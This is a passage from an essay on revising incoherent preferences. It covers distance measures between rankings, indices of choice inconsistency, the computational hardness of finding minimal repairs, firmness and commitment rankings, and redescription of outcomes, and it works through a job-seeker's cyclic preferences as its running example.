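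This pair of cases doesn't seem to work, because a tree with the right probabilities distinguishes them. The patient's certainty will be correct, but the traveller's will be wrong half the time, because which time he forgets doesn't depend on when the train leaves. Spohn's tree gives false certainty a probability of zero, which is wrong for the traveller. With Spohn's utilities (2 for the good outcomes, −2 for an unnecessary treatment or a long wait, −10 for an untreated disease or a missed train), the test raises the patient's expected utility from 0 to 1. Once false certainty has its proper probability, not writing down the times lowers the traveller's expected utility from 0 to −1.

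His other pair of cases concerns tastes and is harder to resolve. Late one evening, a man sees a €3,000 holiday in a brochure and wants it. He can commit himself to booking it in the morning, or sleep on it and perhaps lose interest. Another man is about to walk past street hawkers selling goods he doesn't think are worth even €5. He can ignore them, or listen and perhaps be persuaded to buy. In both cases there is an even chance that the preference will reverse, but it seems reasonable to sleep on the holiday and ignore the hawkers. Spohn thinks the missing factor is whether the person regards his later standpoint as superior or inferior to his present one.

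A defender of the trees can describe the cases in more detail, such as by adding that the second man would hate to have been manipulated. Spohn concedes that this might separate his examples, but he expects subtler ones to raise the same problem. The argument doesn't refute AGM-style revision, because that isn't a theory of planning and begins only once the new preference has arrived.

The example of the hawkers does cast doubt on its rule that revision always accepts the input, though. The rule makes sense when the input is an observation, but a liking for trinkets that a hawker has just talked someone into has no similar claim to priority. The next day, the buyer can disown that liking as the product of an inferior state of mind, without assuming there is any truth about what trinkets are worth. This gives the subjectivist something closer to the trapper's logbook, although it still relies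 on the buyer's judgement about which states of mind to trust.

### What carries over

AGM's methods for preserving consistency need only a set of items and a test for whether they conflict, so they work on the job-seeker's preferences as well as on beliefs about a swan. They produce the same three remainders whether or not there are truths about value, and a selection function can formally pick any of them. In the swan case, the agent had a reason to trust her selection, because the smudged label made one belief less likely to be true than the others. The job-seeker can rank her preferences by how reluctant she would be to give them up, and the formal methods can use that ranking just as easily. But her reluctance might reflect only habit or a bad week on the trains, so she needs a further reason to think that the preferences she is most reluctant to give up are the ones worth keeping.

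## Measuring a repair and finding the smallest one

Before she knows which of her preferences are worth keeping, the job-seeker can work out how much each repair would change. The amount depends on what she counts and on the standard that the repaired preferences have to meet.

### Counting pairs and counting losses

The size of Hansson's symmetric difference between an old relation R and a new relation R′ is |R \ R′| + |R′ \ R|, the number of pairs deleted plus the number added. A cruder measure is the number of old strict preferences she no longer holds. The table applies both measures to her cycle, A ≻ B, B ≻ C, C ≻ A.

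| Repair | Transitive? | Pairs changed | Old preferences lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop C ≻ A | No | 1 | 1 |
| Reverse C ≻ A | Yes | 2 | 1 |
| Drop C ≻ A and B ≻ C | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| Drop all three | Yes | 3 | 3 |
| Judge all three jobs equally good | Yes | 3 | 3 |

If she only wants to remove the cycle, the smallest repair is to drop any one of the three preferences, which is a distance of one on either measure. If she wants transitivity, reversing any one preference ties with dropping any two as the smallest repair when counting changed pairs, since each changes two.

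If we count only the preferences she loses, the three reversals are the smallest repairs, because each removes one old preference instead of two. But that count ignores the new preference A ≻ C, although it contradicts what she thought before. Someone who thinks adopting the opposite view is a bigger step than suspending judgement twice would count a reversal as the larger change, and would choose to drop two preferences. The six-way tie depends on the convention that a reversal counts as much as two deletions.

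For complete rankings without ties, a common measure is the Kendall tau distance, the number of pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders. Haret and Wallner, in *An Axiomatic Approach to Revising Preferences*, use it to revise the ranking a, b, c by a new preference for c over a. The three rankings that put c over a are at distances 2, 2 and 3 from the original. These are half the distances of 4, 4 and 6 in the diner's case, where each reversal counts as two changed pairs.

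Slater's 1961 work on paired comparisons applies the same count to comparisons that need not form a ranking. The best ranking is the one that reverses the fewest of them. For the jobs, the best rankings are again those by pay, by interest and by closeness to home, with one reversal each. Slater's measure applies only to complete rankings, so it excludes the repairs that drop two preferences.

### Kemeny and Snell's axioms

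Counting pairs may look arbitrary, but John Kemeny and Laurie Snell derived it from general conditions. Can and Storcken (2013), in *A re-characterization of the Kemeny distance*, state five conditions on the distance between complete rankings, which may contain ties:

- Metric: the distance is never negative, is zero only between identical rankings, is the same in both directions, and is never longer than a detour through a third ranking.
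- Betweenness: if R′ lies between R and R″, the distance from R to R″ is the distance from R to R′ plus the distance from R′ to R″. R′ lies between them if it contains every pair that both contain and no pair that neither contains.
- Neutrality: renaming the options makes no difference.
- Reducibility: if two rankings agree on a block of options at the top or the bottom, leaving out that block makes no difference.
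- Normalisation: the smallest positive distance is one.

The only function that meets all five conditions is again the symmetric difference, known in this setting as the Kemeny distance. Breaking a tie between two options counts as a distance of one.

Can and Storcken proved that reducibility is redundant. The core of their argument takes three neighbouring options in the order x, y, z and reverses them by swapping neighbours. One route swaps the upper two, then the lower two, then the upper two again. Another swaps the lower two, then the upper two, then the lower two. Betweenness makes both routes equally long. If an upper swap adds u to the distance and a lower swap adds l, then 2u + l = u + 2l, so u = l. Repeating this down the ranking shows that a swap adds the same distance wherever it occurs. Giving more weight to changes at the top therefore requires giving up betweenness or neutrality,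 because dropping reducibility alone makes no difference. *A Novel Distance-Based Approach to Constrained Rank Aggregation* (2012) found the same redundancy for rankings without ties, then changed the axioms to allow weighted distances.

Betweenness is the most demanding of the conditions. Without it, one could use what Haret and Wallner call the drastic distance, which is zero between identical rankings and a fixed positive number between any two different ones. All changes are then the same size, so an agent who revises by this distance makes a smallest change even though she forgets all her old preferences as soon as the new one conflicts with them.

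The theorem covers only complete rankings, and the mathematician Kenneth Bogart's later extension covers partial orders, which are transitive but may leave some pairs unranked. Neither covers the distance from a cycle to its repairs. But the result still follows if one imposes the same conditions on all sets of ordered pairs, including cyclic ones. Betweenness then makes the distance for adding or deleting a pair independent of the other pairs present, neutrality makes it equal for all pairs, and normalisation sets it to one. One can still doubt whether betweenness is a reasonable condition to impose on incoherent preferences.

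A neutral measure can't break the job-seeker's tie unless it uses information about the jobs or her preferences beyond the cycle itself. Renaming A as B, B as C and C as A leaves her cycle unchanged, but it turns the repair that drops C ≻ A into the one that drops A ≻ B. Every neutral measure must therefore give these two repairs the same size.

### Changes that affect choice

In *A class of dissimilarity semimetrics for preference relations*, Nishimura and Ok (2022) argue that the size of a swap should depend on where in the ranking it occurs. Suppose someone ranks five options. Swapping the top two changes two ordered pairs, and so does swapping the bottom two. But swapping the top two changes what she would choose from all eight menus that contain both, while swapping the bottom two changes her choice only when those are the only two options.

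Their alternative, the top-difference measure, compares choices directly. For each menu, it finds the options that nothing else on the menu beats, first under the old preferences and then under the new ones, and counts the options that are in only one of the two sets. The distance is the sum of these counts over all menus. Swapping the top two of five options gives a distance of 16, while swapping the bottom two gives 2.

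The two approaches also treat indecision differently. Swapping the second and last options in a ranking of four changes six pairs, and so does abandoning every preference. Nishimura and Ok find it hard to accept that these changes are equally large, since the swap affects four menus and abandoning every preference affects all eleven. Their measure gives 8 for the swap and 17 for abandoning every preference.

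They define the measure only for acyclic preferences, but the formula also gives numbers for the job-seeker's cycle. Dropping C ≻ A comes to 2, reversing it comes to 3, and dropping two preferences comes to 4. So the three reversals are the smallest transitive repairs by this measure. I would not rely on that result, because the difference comes entirely from the menu with all three jobs.

In that menu, the cycle leaves no job unbeaten, reversing one preference leaves one, and deleting two preferences leaves two. The formula therefore counts each job that becomes acceptable as a further departure from the original cycle, though making a job acceptable is hardly a fault in a repair.

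### Discarded choices and swaps

Economists usually start from what people choose, not from what they say they prefer, and ask how far the choices are from maximising any single ranking. The Houtman–Maks index, from 1985, is the smallest number or share of choices that an analyst must discard before one ranking explains the rest. Apesteguia and Ballester, in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare* (2015), propose the swaps index instead. For each choice, they count the options on the menu that a given ranking P places above the chosen one. If f(S, a) is the share of observations in which the person chooses a from menu S, the index is the minimum, over all rankings P, of

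Σ f(S, a) × |{x ∈ S : x P a}|.

If the job-seeker chooses once from each pair of jobs and follows her cycle, both indices equal one third, and the same three rankings tie. The indices always agree on pairs, because at most one option can rank above the chosen one, but they can differ on larger menus. Suppose someone chooses consistently among k options, except that in a small share α of cases she takes an inferior option from the full menu. The Houtman–Maks index is α whichever inferior option she takes, while the swaps index is α if she takes the second best and α(k − 1) if she takes the worst.

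The two can also select different rankings. Suppose a canteen offers different combinations of dishes A, B and C. A customer takes A all ten times he is offered only A and B, and all ten times he is offered only A and C. When offered only B and C, he takes C three times and B twice. When offered all three, he takes A ten times, B three times and C never.

| Ranking | Choices to discard | Swaps |
|---|---|---|
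| A, B, C | 6 | 6 |
| A, C, B | 5 | 8 |

Houtman and Maks's method selects the ranking A, C, B because that ranking fits more of the choices. The swaps index selects A, B, C because, under A, C, B, he passed over two better dishes each time he took B from the full menu.

Apesteguia and Ballester prove that their swaps index recovers a person's true ranking if, for any two options, the person chooses the better one more often than the worse across all the menus that contain both. Several standard models of random error have this property, but it can fail when people overlook good options. They also show that seven conditions single out the swaps index, up to a scaling factor. One is neutrality, and another lets the analyst break a mistake on a large menu into mistakes about pairs.

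These results assume that there is a true ranking behind the errors, which the economist tries to estimate. But the job-seeker's cycle may follow from her two-out-of-three rule without any error. If so, there is no true ranking to recover, and the nearest ranking is only one she could adopt.

Measuring inconsistency is also difficult when options vary continuously, because a tiny change in one choice can remove a conflict. Chen, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation*, describe a shopper who spends 12 on each of two occasions. When two goods cost 2 and 1, she buys four units of each, although a basket of two and five units would have cost only 9. When the prices are 1 and 2, she buys the basket of two and five, although four of each would also have cost exactly 12. These purchases conflict, but they would not have if her first basket had held slightly less of the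 first good and slightly more of the second, because it would then have cost just over 12 at the second prices.

Chen and colleagues prove that no index of ordinary consumer choice can be both continuous and accurate, meaning zero exactly when the choices are consistent. The Houtman–Maks index is accurate but discontinuous, while the swaps index is continuous but is zero for some inconsistent purchases. With finitely many options, such as three jobs, the swaps index has both properties.

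### Measuring changes in value

Richard Bradley's Bayesian model represents preferences by numbers. The agent has a probability function p and a desirability function v, and she prefers X to Y when v(X) is greater than v(Y). Suppose an experience changes her probabilities or desirabilities for a set of mutually exclusive possibilities E₁, …, Eₙ, one of which must hold. Bradley's rule, generalised conditioning, then gives the new desirability v\* of any prospect X:

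v\*(X) = Σ [v(X and Eᵢ) + v\*(Eᵢ) − v(Eᵢ)] × p\*(Eᵢ | X).

The rule is appropriate if her preferences conditional on each Eᵢ stay the same. When her beliefs don't change, it simplifies to

v\*(X) = v(X) + Σ [v\*(Eᵢ) − v(Eᵢ)] × p(Eᵢ | X).

For example, if the desirability of eating at the Afghan restaurant falls by 2, and an office dinner has a 50% chance of being held there, the desirability of the dinner falls by 1.

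Grüne-Yanoff points out that the rule doesn't help the diner who has just come to prefer Chinese food to Afghan. The three restaurants are the possibilities Eᵢ, so she must choose their new values before she can apply the rule. To guide that choice, Grüne-Yanoff adds two measures of similarity and compares them with Hansson's. The first counts the options whose desirability she must reassign. The second is the average difference between old and new desirabilities, after dividing each set of values by its own mean. The old values are 3 for Afghan, 2 for Bangladeshi and 1 for Chinese, and the new values are also evenly spaced.

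| New ranking | Pairs changed | Values reassigned | Average value difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| B ≻ C ≻ A | 4 | 1 | 2/3 |
| C ≻ A ≻ B | 4 | 1 | 2/3 |
| C ≻ B ≻ A | 6 | 2 | 2/3 |

The complete reversal is the largest change on the first two measures. On the third it ties with the others, because the same total amount of value moves in every case. For example, in B ≻ C ≻ A, A falls by two steps and B and C rise by one each. In the complete reversal, A falls by two and C rises by two.

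A fourth option makes the disagreement wider. The agent starts with A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D and comes to prefer C to A. Twelve complete rankings contain the new preference, and these four are nearest on at least one measure:

| New ranking | What moves | Pairs changed | Values reassigned | Average value difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C ≻ A ≻ B ≻ D | C to the top | 4 | 1 | 2/5 |
| B ≻ C ≻ A ≻ D | A to just below C | 4 | 1 | 2/5 |
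| B ≻ C ≻ D ≻ A | A to the bottom | 6 | 1 | 3/5 |
| C ≻ B ≻ A ≻ D | A and C change places | 6 | 2 | 2/5 |

Counting reassigned values adds the third ranking to the winners, since only A moves, even though it falls below three options it used to rank above. Averaging value differences adds the fourth, since A and C each move just two steps. Grüne-Yanoff prefers counting pairs, arguing that how demanding a revision is depends on how many comparative judgements the agent has to change. The two value measures yield just the original two winners only if one accepts only the rankings that both measures select.

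The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Bayesian side, because even spacing discards information about how strongly the agent prefers one option to another, and that information is the main reason to use numbers. A more basic problem is that neither value measure works for repairing a cycle. No desirability function can make v(A) > v(B) > v(C) > v(A), so the job-seeker has no old values from which to measure the change.

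### Finding the smallest repair

With three jobs, she can list the repairs by hand. For longer lists, the difficulty depends heavily on her goal. Giving up one chosen preference in a transitive ranking is easy. To give up A ≻ B, the algorithm of Alechina and colleagues deletes X ≻ B for each option X ranked between A and B, and then deletes A ≻ B. This takes time proportional to the number of options. No method can remove fewer preferences, because the chains A ≻ X ≻ B for different options X have no preference in common.

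Giving up several preferences is much harder, because handling them one at a time can delete more than necessary. Suppose an agent with the ranking A ≻ B ≻ C wants to give up both A ≻ C and A ≻ B. If she starts with A ≻ C, the algorithm also deletes B ≻ C, and when she then gives up A ≻ B she has no preferences left. If she had considered both together, she could have deleted only those two and kept B ≻ C. Alechina and colleagues prove that finding the smallest contraction by a set of preferences is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. Their proof shows that the problem includes a known hard problem, separating given pairs of points in a network by cutting the fewest links.

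Removing cycles raises a similar problem. Suppose the job-seeker manages to compare D with A and B after all, and prefers B to D and D to A. She now has a second cycle, A ≻ B, B ≻ D, D ≻ A. If she deals with the cycles separately, she may drop C ≻ A and then D ≻ A. But both cycles contain A ≻ B, so dropping A ≻ B alone would have removed both.

Computer scientists call this the feedback arc set problem. If an arrow runs from each option to every option it beats, a feedback arc set is a set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycle. *Tournament Ranking* (Song, Yang and Zang, 2026) describes the same task as ranking players with as few upsets as possible, where an upset is a match that the lower-ranked player won. When the agent strictly prefers one option in every pair, the fewest deletions that remove all cycles equal the fewest reversals that produce a ranking. Once the cycles are gone, she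 can line up the options so that every remaining arrow points forward, then put back the deleted arrows, reversing any that point backward. Slater's measure therefore leads to the same computation.

The problem is NP-hard even for such complete sets of comparisons. For any margin of error, Mathieu and Schudy's method finds a ranking within that margin of the minimum in polynomial time. But *Approximation Schemes for the Betweenness Problem in Tournaments and Related Ranking Problems* (2009) gives such a scheme a running time that includes a factor of 2 raised to roughly 1/ε⁶, where ε is the margin. For a margin of 10%, that exponent is about a million, so the guarantee has little practical value. Although gaps made the diner's preferences easier to revise, the known guarantees are even weaker when there are gaps. According to Song and colleagues, the best approximation for graphs in general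 can exceed the minimum by a factor that grows slowly with the number of options n, on the order of log n × log log n.

An agent can sometimes prove that her repair is the smallest without searching through the others. If she finds three cycles, no two of which share a preference, she must drop at least three preferences, one from each cycle. For any tournament (a complete set of strict comparisons) on five options, the largest number of such cycles equals the smallest number of preferences she must drop. Song and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the smallest repair in every tournament where the corresponding equality holds for all weightings of the comparisons. Its running time grows at most as the ninth power of the number of options.

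Even finding out which job could come first after a smallest repair is hard. *Determining a Slater Winner is Complete for Parallel Access to NP* (2021) shows that this problem is among the hardest in a class that theorists believe is larger than NP. But all these results concern how the work grows as the list gets longer. Ten jobs have about 3.6 million possible rankings, and an ordinary computer can check every one and list all those that tie for the smallest change.

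## Choosing among equally small repairs

At least three of the job-seeker's smallest repairs tie, so listing them all still leaves her with a choice. Renaming A as B, B as C and C as A leaves her cycle unchanged, so no neutral measure of size can break the tie. A rule that uses only her comparisons and ignores the names of the jobs cannot choose a single strict ranking either, because the renaming changes every strict ranking. For example, if the rule turned her cycle into A, B, C, it would have to turn the renamed cycle into B, C, A. The two cycles are the same, so the rule would have to give two different results for one input.

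The argument does not depend on the size of the change, so it applies to every repair rule that ignores names, including rules that do not measure change. Only two coherent sets of preferences among the three jobs stay the same under the renaming: having no preferences, and judging the jobs equally good. A rule that ignores names could return either of these, all three rankings together, or one of the rankings chosen at random with equal chances.

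The diner's tie is slightly different because no renaming of the restaurants leaves the ranking A ≻ B ≻ C unchanged. A rule could therefore break her tie without using names, for instance by always moving the newly preferred restaurant up. But such a rule treats rising and falling differently, which she may have no reason to do. A rule that treats them alike can't break the tie. Reversing all her preferences and then swapping the names A and C leaves her old ranking and her new preference C ≻ A unchanged, but it exchanges the two smallest revisions, C ≻ A ≻ B and B ≻ C ≻ A. In both cases, breaking the tie takes something beyond the comparisons.

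### Keeping every smallest result

Haret and Wallner offer two models of preference revision, and their "irresolute" model leaves ties unbroken. The agent's old and new preferences are statements that join strict preferences with "and", such as "a ≻ b and b ≻ c". Among the complete rankings that satisfy the new statement, the agent keeps those nearest to a ranking that satisfies the old one. If abc stands for the ranking with a at the top and c at the bottom, revising abc by c ≻ a yields two rankings, cab and bca.

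Six AGM-style postulates characterise models of this type. For example, the new preferences must hold after the revision, and if they don't conflict with the old ones, the agent combines the two. Haret and Wallner show that a method satisfies all six exactly when it selects the best available rankings from some ordering of all complete rankings in which those that fit the old preferences come first. The ordering may contain ties, and distance is one way to generate it.

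It would be convenient to state the result as a single list of preferences, in the same form as the input. They prove that this is not always possible if the distance meets four conditions:

- The distance from one ranking to another is the same in both directions.
- Renaming the options makes no difference.
- If one ranking reverses fewer pairs of the original than another does, it is nearer to the original.
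- Sections that two rankings share at the top or bottom make no difference.

The proof needs only three options. Renaming a as c, b as a and c as b turns abc into cab and bca into abc, so the distance from abc to bca equals the distance from cab to abc. By the first condition, this is also the distance from abc to cab. So bca and cab are equally far from abc, and the third condition makes both nearer than cba. The only preference they share is c ≻ a, but c ≻ a alone also allows cba, so no list of strict preferences allows exactly these two rankings. The fourth condition extends the result to longer lists of options.

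The job-seeker has the same difficulty, but worse. The rankings by pay, by interest and by closeness to home share no preference, so the list of shared preferences is empty and allows all six rankings, including the three that reverse two of her preferences. She can report her position accurately only by saying that she ranks the jobs by pay, by interest or by closeness to home.

The theorem does not apply to the drastic distance from the previous section, which violates the third condition. Haret and Wallner conjecture that no other method satisfying their six postulates always yields a single list. If they are right, an agent who insists on one list has to forget all her old preferences whenever a new one conflicts with them.

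### Ranking comparisons by how firmly the agent holds them

Some applications need a single ranking. In Haret and Wallner's example, a streaming service shows a user an arthouse film, a biopic and a comedy, in that order, and the user then says the comedy is better than the arthouse film. The service must decide where to put the biopic. Their other model, resolute revision, settles this with an entrenchment ranking, which lists the most firmly held comparisons first. The entrenchment ranking includes only comparisons between neighbours, such as a ≻ b and b ≻ c in the ranking abc.

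The procedure starts with the new preference and every old one that is not part of a conflict with it. It then goes through the neighbouring comparisons from most to least firm, adding each one with its consequences unless that would create a cycle. Suppose the agent ranks four options in the order abcd, comes to prefer c to a, and holds a ≻ b most firmly, then b ≻ c, then c ≻ d.

| Comparison considered | What happens | Preferences so far |
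|---|---|---|
| None yet | The conflict doesn't involve d | c ≻ a, and d below the other three |
| a ≻ b | Added | c, a, b, d |
| b ≻ c | Skipped, because it would create a cycle | c, a, b, d |
| c ≻ d | Already present | c, a, b, d |

The result is cabd. If she had held b ≻ c most firmly, it would have been bcad.

Four postulates describe this kind of revision without mentioning firmness. If the new preferences are consistent, the agent must build her new ranking only from them and her old comparisons. This excludes cbad, which places c above b and b above a although neither her old nor her new preferences support either comparison. If the new preferences contradict each other, she keeps her old ranking. The wording of the preferences doesn't affect the result. Finally, if the ranking she reaches by accepting one statement also satisfies a second, accepting both at once must lead to the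 same ranking.

Haret and Wallner's main theorem states that a method satisfies these postulates exactly when some firmness ranking generates it through the procedure. To find which of two comparisons is firmer, they choose an input that rules out keeping both. For a ≻ b and c ≻ d in the ranking abcd, the input is b ≻ c and d ≻ a. The agent must then end with either dabc, which keeps a ≻ b, or bcda, which keeps c ≻ d, and the comparison that is kept counts as firmer.

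The theorem does not hold as stated, because the procedure can leave some alternatives unranked relative to each other. One counterexample again uses abcd with the same order of firmness, but the new preferences are c ≻ a and d ≻ b. Every old comparison is now part of some cycle, so the procedure starts with just the two new ones. It adds a ≻ b, skips b ≻ c and adds c ≻ d. This puts c at the top and b at the bottom but does not rank a against d, although the result is supposed to be a complete ranking. Restoring the old preference a ≻ d would give cadb. When the input is a single comparison, as in the film example, the procedure always produces a complete ranking.

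Firmness can also select a change that isn't the smallest. Suppose the agent with the ranking abcd comes to prefer d to a, and holds a ≻ b most firmly, then c ≻ d, then b ≻ c. The procedure gives cdab, which reverses four pairs, whereas dabc would reverse only three. Each of these rankings gives up one neighbouring comparison, so the model in effect measures the size of a change by how many neighbouring comparisons it gives up. Counting only these comparisons is debatable. Haret and Wallner single them out because transitivity cannot produce them from other comparisons, which suggests that the agent holds them in their own right. But neighbours are often the options she finds hardest to tell apart, so she may be certain that a is better than d and unsure about every step in between.

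The same idea works for the job-seeker's cycle, although the model officially starts from a coherent ranking. She adds her three preferences in order of firmness, and the last one would complete the cycle, so she reverses it. She only needs to know which preference she holds least firmly. *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*, however, describes an earlier version of the model in which the agent tries to add equally firm comparisons together and gives up all of them if that creates a cycle. If the job-seeker holds her three preferences equally firmly, she loses them all, as she did under the AGM recipe.

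### Where a firmness ranking could come from

*An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* claims only to ensure that the agent makes her choices coherently, not to identify the right choice. Haret and Wallner credit the idea behind the ranking to Amartya Sen, who suggested in 1977 that people can resolve conflicts among their preferences by using preferences over those preferences. Sen had whole orderings in mind, such as the one that reflects a person's own welfare and the one that reflects her moral views, so on his version the job-seeker would compare the three rankings directly. Richard Jeffrey had discussed such higher-order preferences in 1974. A person can find it hard to give up a preference he doesn't want to keep, as when a smoker holds his preference for cigarettes very firmly but would rather not have it.

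In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli (2023) distinguish the firmness of a preference from its strength. In their example, Doyle and Paris are medical students who prefer medicine to physics equally strongly. After both watch a patient die, Doyle switches to physics and Paris stays. Neither has learned anything new about medicine, so Strohmaier and Messerli explain the difference by commitment, which is how robust a preference is in the face of experience. A fickle lover has a strong preference but little commitment to it. Most people's preference for having $1,010 in the bank over $1,000 is weak but firm, since they would do little to satisfy it, but it would take something like a religious conversion to change it.

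Under the theory, when an experience changes someone's preferences, the new ordering is the one that fits the experience while abandoning the smallest total of commitments. The change happens only if the experience is more intense than that total. If the patient's death has an intensity of 7, and the commitments to medicine over physics total 6 for Doyle and 8 for Paris, only Doyle changes his mind.

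Adding up commitments lets the job-seeker weigh how firmly she holds her preferences against how many she loses. If her commitments are 8 to A ≻ B, 5 to B ≻ C and 3 to C ≻ A, she should give up C ≻ A. Bringing back the fourth job adds B ≻ D and D ≻ A, which create a second cycle through A ≻ B. Dropping A ≻ B alone is the repair with the fewest deletions, but it loses a commitment of 8. If her commitments to B ≻ D and D ≻ A are 4 and 6, she can instead drop C ≻ A and B ≻ D, losing a total commitment of 7 and keeping the preference she holds most firmly. If her commitment to A ≻ B were only 6, dropping it alone would lose less. Using commitments this way extends the theory, which concerns experiences that push a person towards a particular preference, whereas noticing a cycle doesn't.

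Some recent work on Bayesian updating makes the choice of what to protect explicit. Wang's *Preference Bayesianism* (2024) represents new information as preferences and requires the agent to accept it with the smallest change. *Preference revision and Bayesian updating* (*Synthese*, 2026) develops a theory of this kind in which the agent uses the preferences she trusts more as "reference anchors". Suppose a racegoer prefers to bet on the favourite over an outsider, but would prefer the outsider if it rained. Then it rains. If she anchors her conditional preferences, she now prefers to bet on the outsider. If she anchors her overall preference for the favourite, she keeps it and has to change her view about which horse to back in the rain.

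The article proves that if the anchors are conditional preferences together with preferences among outcomes that don't depend on events, exactly one result is permissible, the one Bayesian updating gives. Other anchors can give different results. *Bayesian update rules and minimal-change preference revision* (2026) finds a similar dependence for agents whose beliefs are too vague for exact probabilities and who use a set of probability functions instead. Suppose such an agent knows that a coin is fair, then learns that it landed heads if and only if some claim is true, and she has no idea how likely that claim is. The standard rule updates each function separately, and the probability of heads spreads from one half to anything between zero and one, an effect known as dilation. She is then no longer indifferent between betting on heads and betting on tails. She can prevent dilation by including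 among her anchors the judgement that heads and tails are equally likely.

The racegoer has a good reason for anchoring her conditional preference. It was already about a race in the rain, so the rain gives her no reason to revise it, and she can see this before working out which bet it favours. The job-seeker would be in a similar position if she had decided in advance which of her comparisons to distrust if they conflicted, but most people don't plan for this.

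### Whether her own values choose the repair

If firmness is just resistance to change, preferences are easy to rank by how intense an experience it would take to dislodge each one. The ranking cannot be circular, because every preference has a position on a single scale. (Whether one scale fits all experiences is an empirical question, and Strohmaier and Messerli treat their numbers as provisional.) But resistance to change gives a preference little authority. The book suggests that personality, social pressure and institutions may all affect commitments. It also links commitment to autonomy, through Harry Frankfurt's view that what a person cares about makes up her own standpoint. That seems right for some commitments and wrong for others, such as the smoker's.

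So the ranking should probably reflect which preferences she wants to keep. But that ranking may not be coherent. Suppose the job-seeker asks how well each criterion supports each of her three preferences. On pay, A is far ahead of B, and B is slightly ahead of C. On interest, B is far ahead of C, and C is slightly ahead of A. On closeness to home, C is far ahead of A, and A is slightly ahead of B.

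| Criterion | Supports strongly | Supports weakly | Opposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | A ≻ B | B ≻ C | C ≻ A |
| Interest | B ≻ C | C ≻ A | A ≻ B |
| Closeness to home | C ≻ A | A ≻ B | B ≻ C |

If she applies her two-out-of-three rule to this table, she would rather keep A ≻ B than B ≻ C, rather keep B ≻ C than C ≻ A, and rather keep C ≻ A than A ≻ B. Her ranking of her preferences is therefore circular, like her ranking of the jobs. She could try to repair it by consulting her preferences about which parts of it to keep, but few people have such preferences, and any she has may be circular too.

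A defender of firmness rankings can reply that, to break one cycle, the agent needs only one preference that she would give up before either of the others, not a complete ranking. She may well have such a preference even if she couldn't say how the other two compare. This answers the objection in many cases, but not in the one in the table, where her values don't favour one repair over another. She might still endorse choosing by lottery, because it treats the three preferences alike and she wants to be rid of the cycle. Her values would then support the method of choosing, but chance would decide which job she takes.

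Another worry is that a ranking inferred from the repair itself doesn't explain the repair. If the job-seeker tosses a coin and drops C ≻ A, anyone can say afterwards that she held C ≻ A least firmly, but that only describes what she did. The same problem arises with the contraction algorithm of Alechina and colleagues. When Alice stops preferring apples to bananas, the program could delete either her preferences for oranges and pears over bananas or her preferences for apples over oranges and pears. Adding her new preference for bananas over apples then puts bananas at the top in the first case and apples at the bottom in the second. The program always does the first, because its loop is written that way. An observer could describe it as treating comparisons near the top of a ranking as the most firmly held, but it would make the same deletions if Alice had heard bad news about apples instead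 of good news about bananas.

Under Haret and Wallner's postulates, a ranking inferred from one revision can be used to predict others. *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* gives the example of an agent who revises abcd by d ≻ a and keeps a ≻ b in preference to b ≻ c and c ≻ d. If she later has to accept c ≻ d as well as d ≻ a, she should again keep a ≻ b and give up b ≻ c. An agent who chooses at random each time will often fail to do this.

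This inference can fail, though. Suppose she holds a ≻ b most firmly, then b ≻ c, then c ≻ d. If she revises by d ≻ a alone, she gets dabc and loses c ≻ d. If the input also includes c ≻ a, she gets cdab, which keeps c ≻ d but loses the firmer b ≻ c. This happens because c ≻ a rules out keeping both a ≻ b and b ≻ c, and once b ≻ c is gone, she can keep c ≻ d. The paper therefore restricts its claims to inputs that don't interfere with each other in this way.

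Passing the test shows that a pattern is stable, and Alechina's program has a stable pattern too. Strohmaier and Messerli face a similar difficulty. They leave open whether a commitment is a separate mental state that protects a preference or just the preference's robustness. If it is just robustness, then saying that Paris kept her preference because of her commitment means little more than that the preference was hard to change. They acknowledge that testing the theory may require measuring how intense experiences are without relying on the changes those experiences cause.

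For the job-seeker, evidence from before the repair would be more convincing. If she told a friend last year that she didn't trust her liking for jobs near home, or has repeatedly accepted long commutes for better pay and been glad afterwards, then dropping C ≻ A follows a priority she already had and still accepts. If she finds no such evidence, she can still decide now that pay matters most, but that decision adds a new priority to her values.

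## How the description of options changes the smallest repair

Every repair so far has started from a fixed list of options, such as three jobs or three restaurants. A different list can make a cycle disappear or change which repair is smallest.

The best-known example comes from John Broome's book *Weighing Goods* (1991). Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him, and he would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because he thinks it cowardly to turn down mountaineering to stay at home. Turning it down to visit Rome strikes him as cultured. His preferences H ≻ R, R ≻ M and M ≻ H form a cycle.

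Maurice can reply that he was comparing four options rather than three. Let Hᵣ be staying at home when the alternative was Rome, and Hₘ staying at home when the alternative was mountaineering. Only Hₘ makes him a coward, so his ranking is Hᵣ ≻ R ≻ M ≻ Hₘ. This ranking has no cycle, and he hasn't changed his mind about anything, so the size of this repair is zero on any measure of lost or altered preferences. Philosophers call this reindividuation of outcomes.

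Redescribing the options is sometimes plainly right. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, retells Amartya Sen's case of a dinner guest who chooses between two pieces of fruit and leaves the other for the host. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but when offered the two apples, he politely takes the small one. His choices form a cycle if the options are described only as pieces of fruit, but few people would tell him to repair his preferences.

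### The danger that nothing counts as a cycle

*Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) describes Herb, a less sympathetic character than Maurice. Herb buys shares only for the return, but he hates Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen, hates Volkswagen when the alternative is Renault, and likes Fiat when the alternative is Renault. He therefore prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat. If he may treat Fiat-instead-of-Renault and Fiat-instead-of-Volkswagen as different outcomes, his cycle disappears, as Maurice's did.

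Relabelling the options can make any preferences between pairs transitive. If we label each option with the alternative it was compared with, each labelled option appears in only one comparison. Every option in a cycle has to appear in two, so the relabelled preferences can't form a cycle. In 1975 the psychologist Amos Tversky argued that without limits on how to describe consequences, someone can always describe them so that the axioms hold. He concluded that a theory of rational choice has to judge how people evaluate consequences as well as whether they are consistent.

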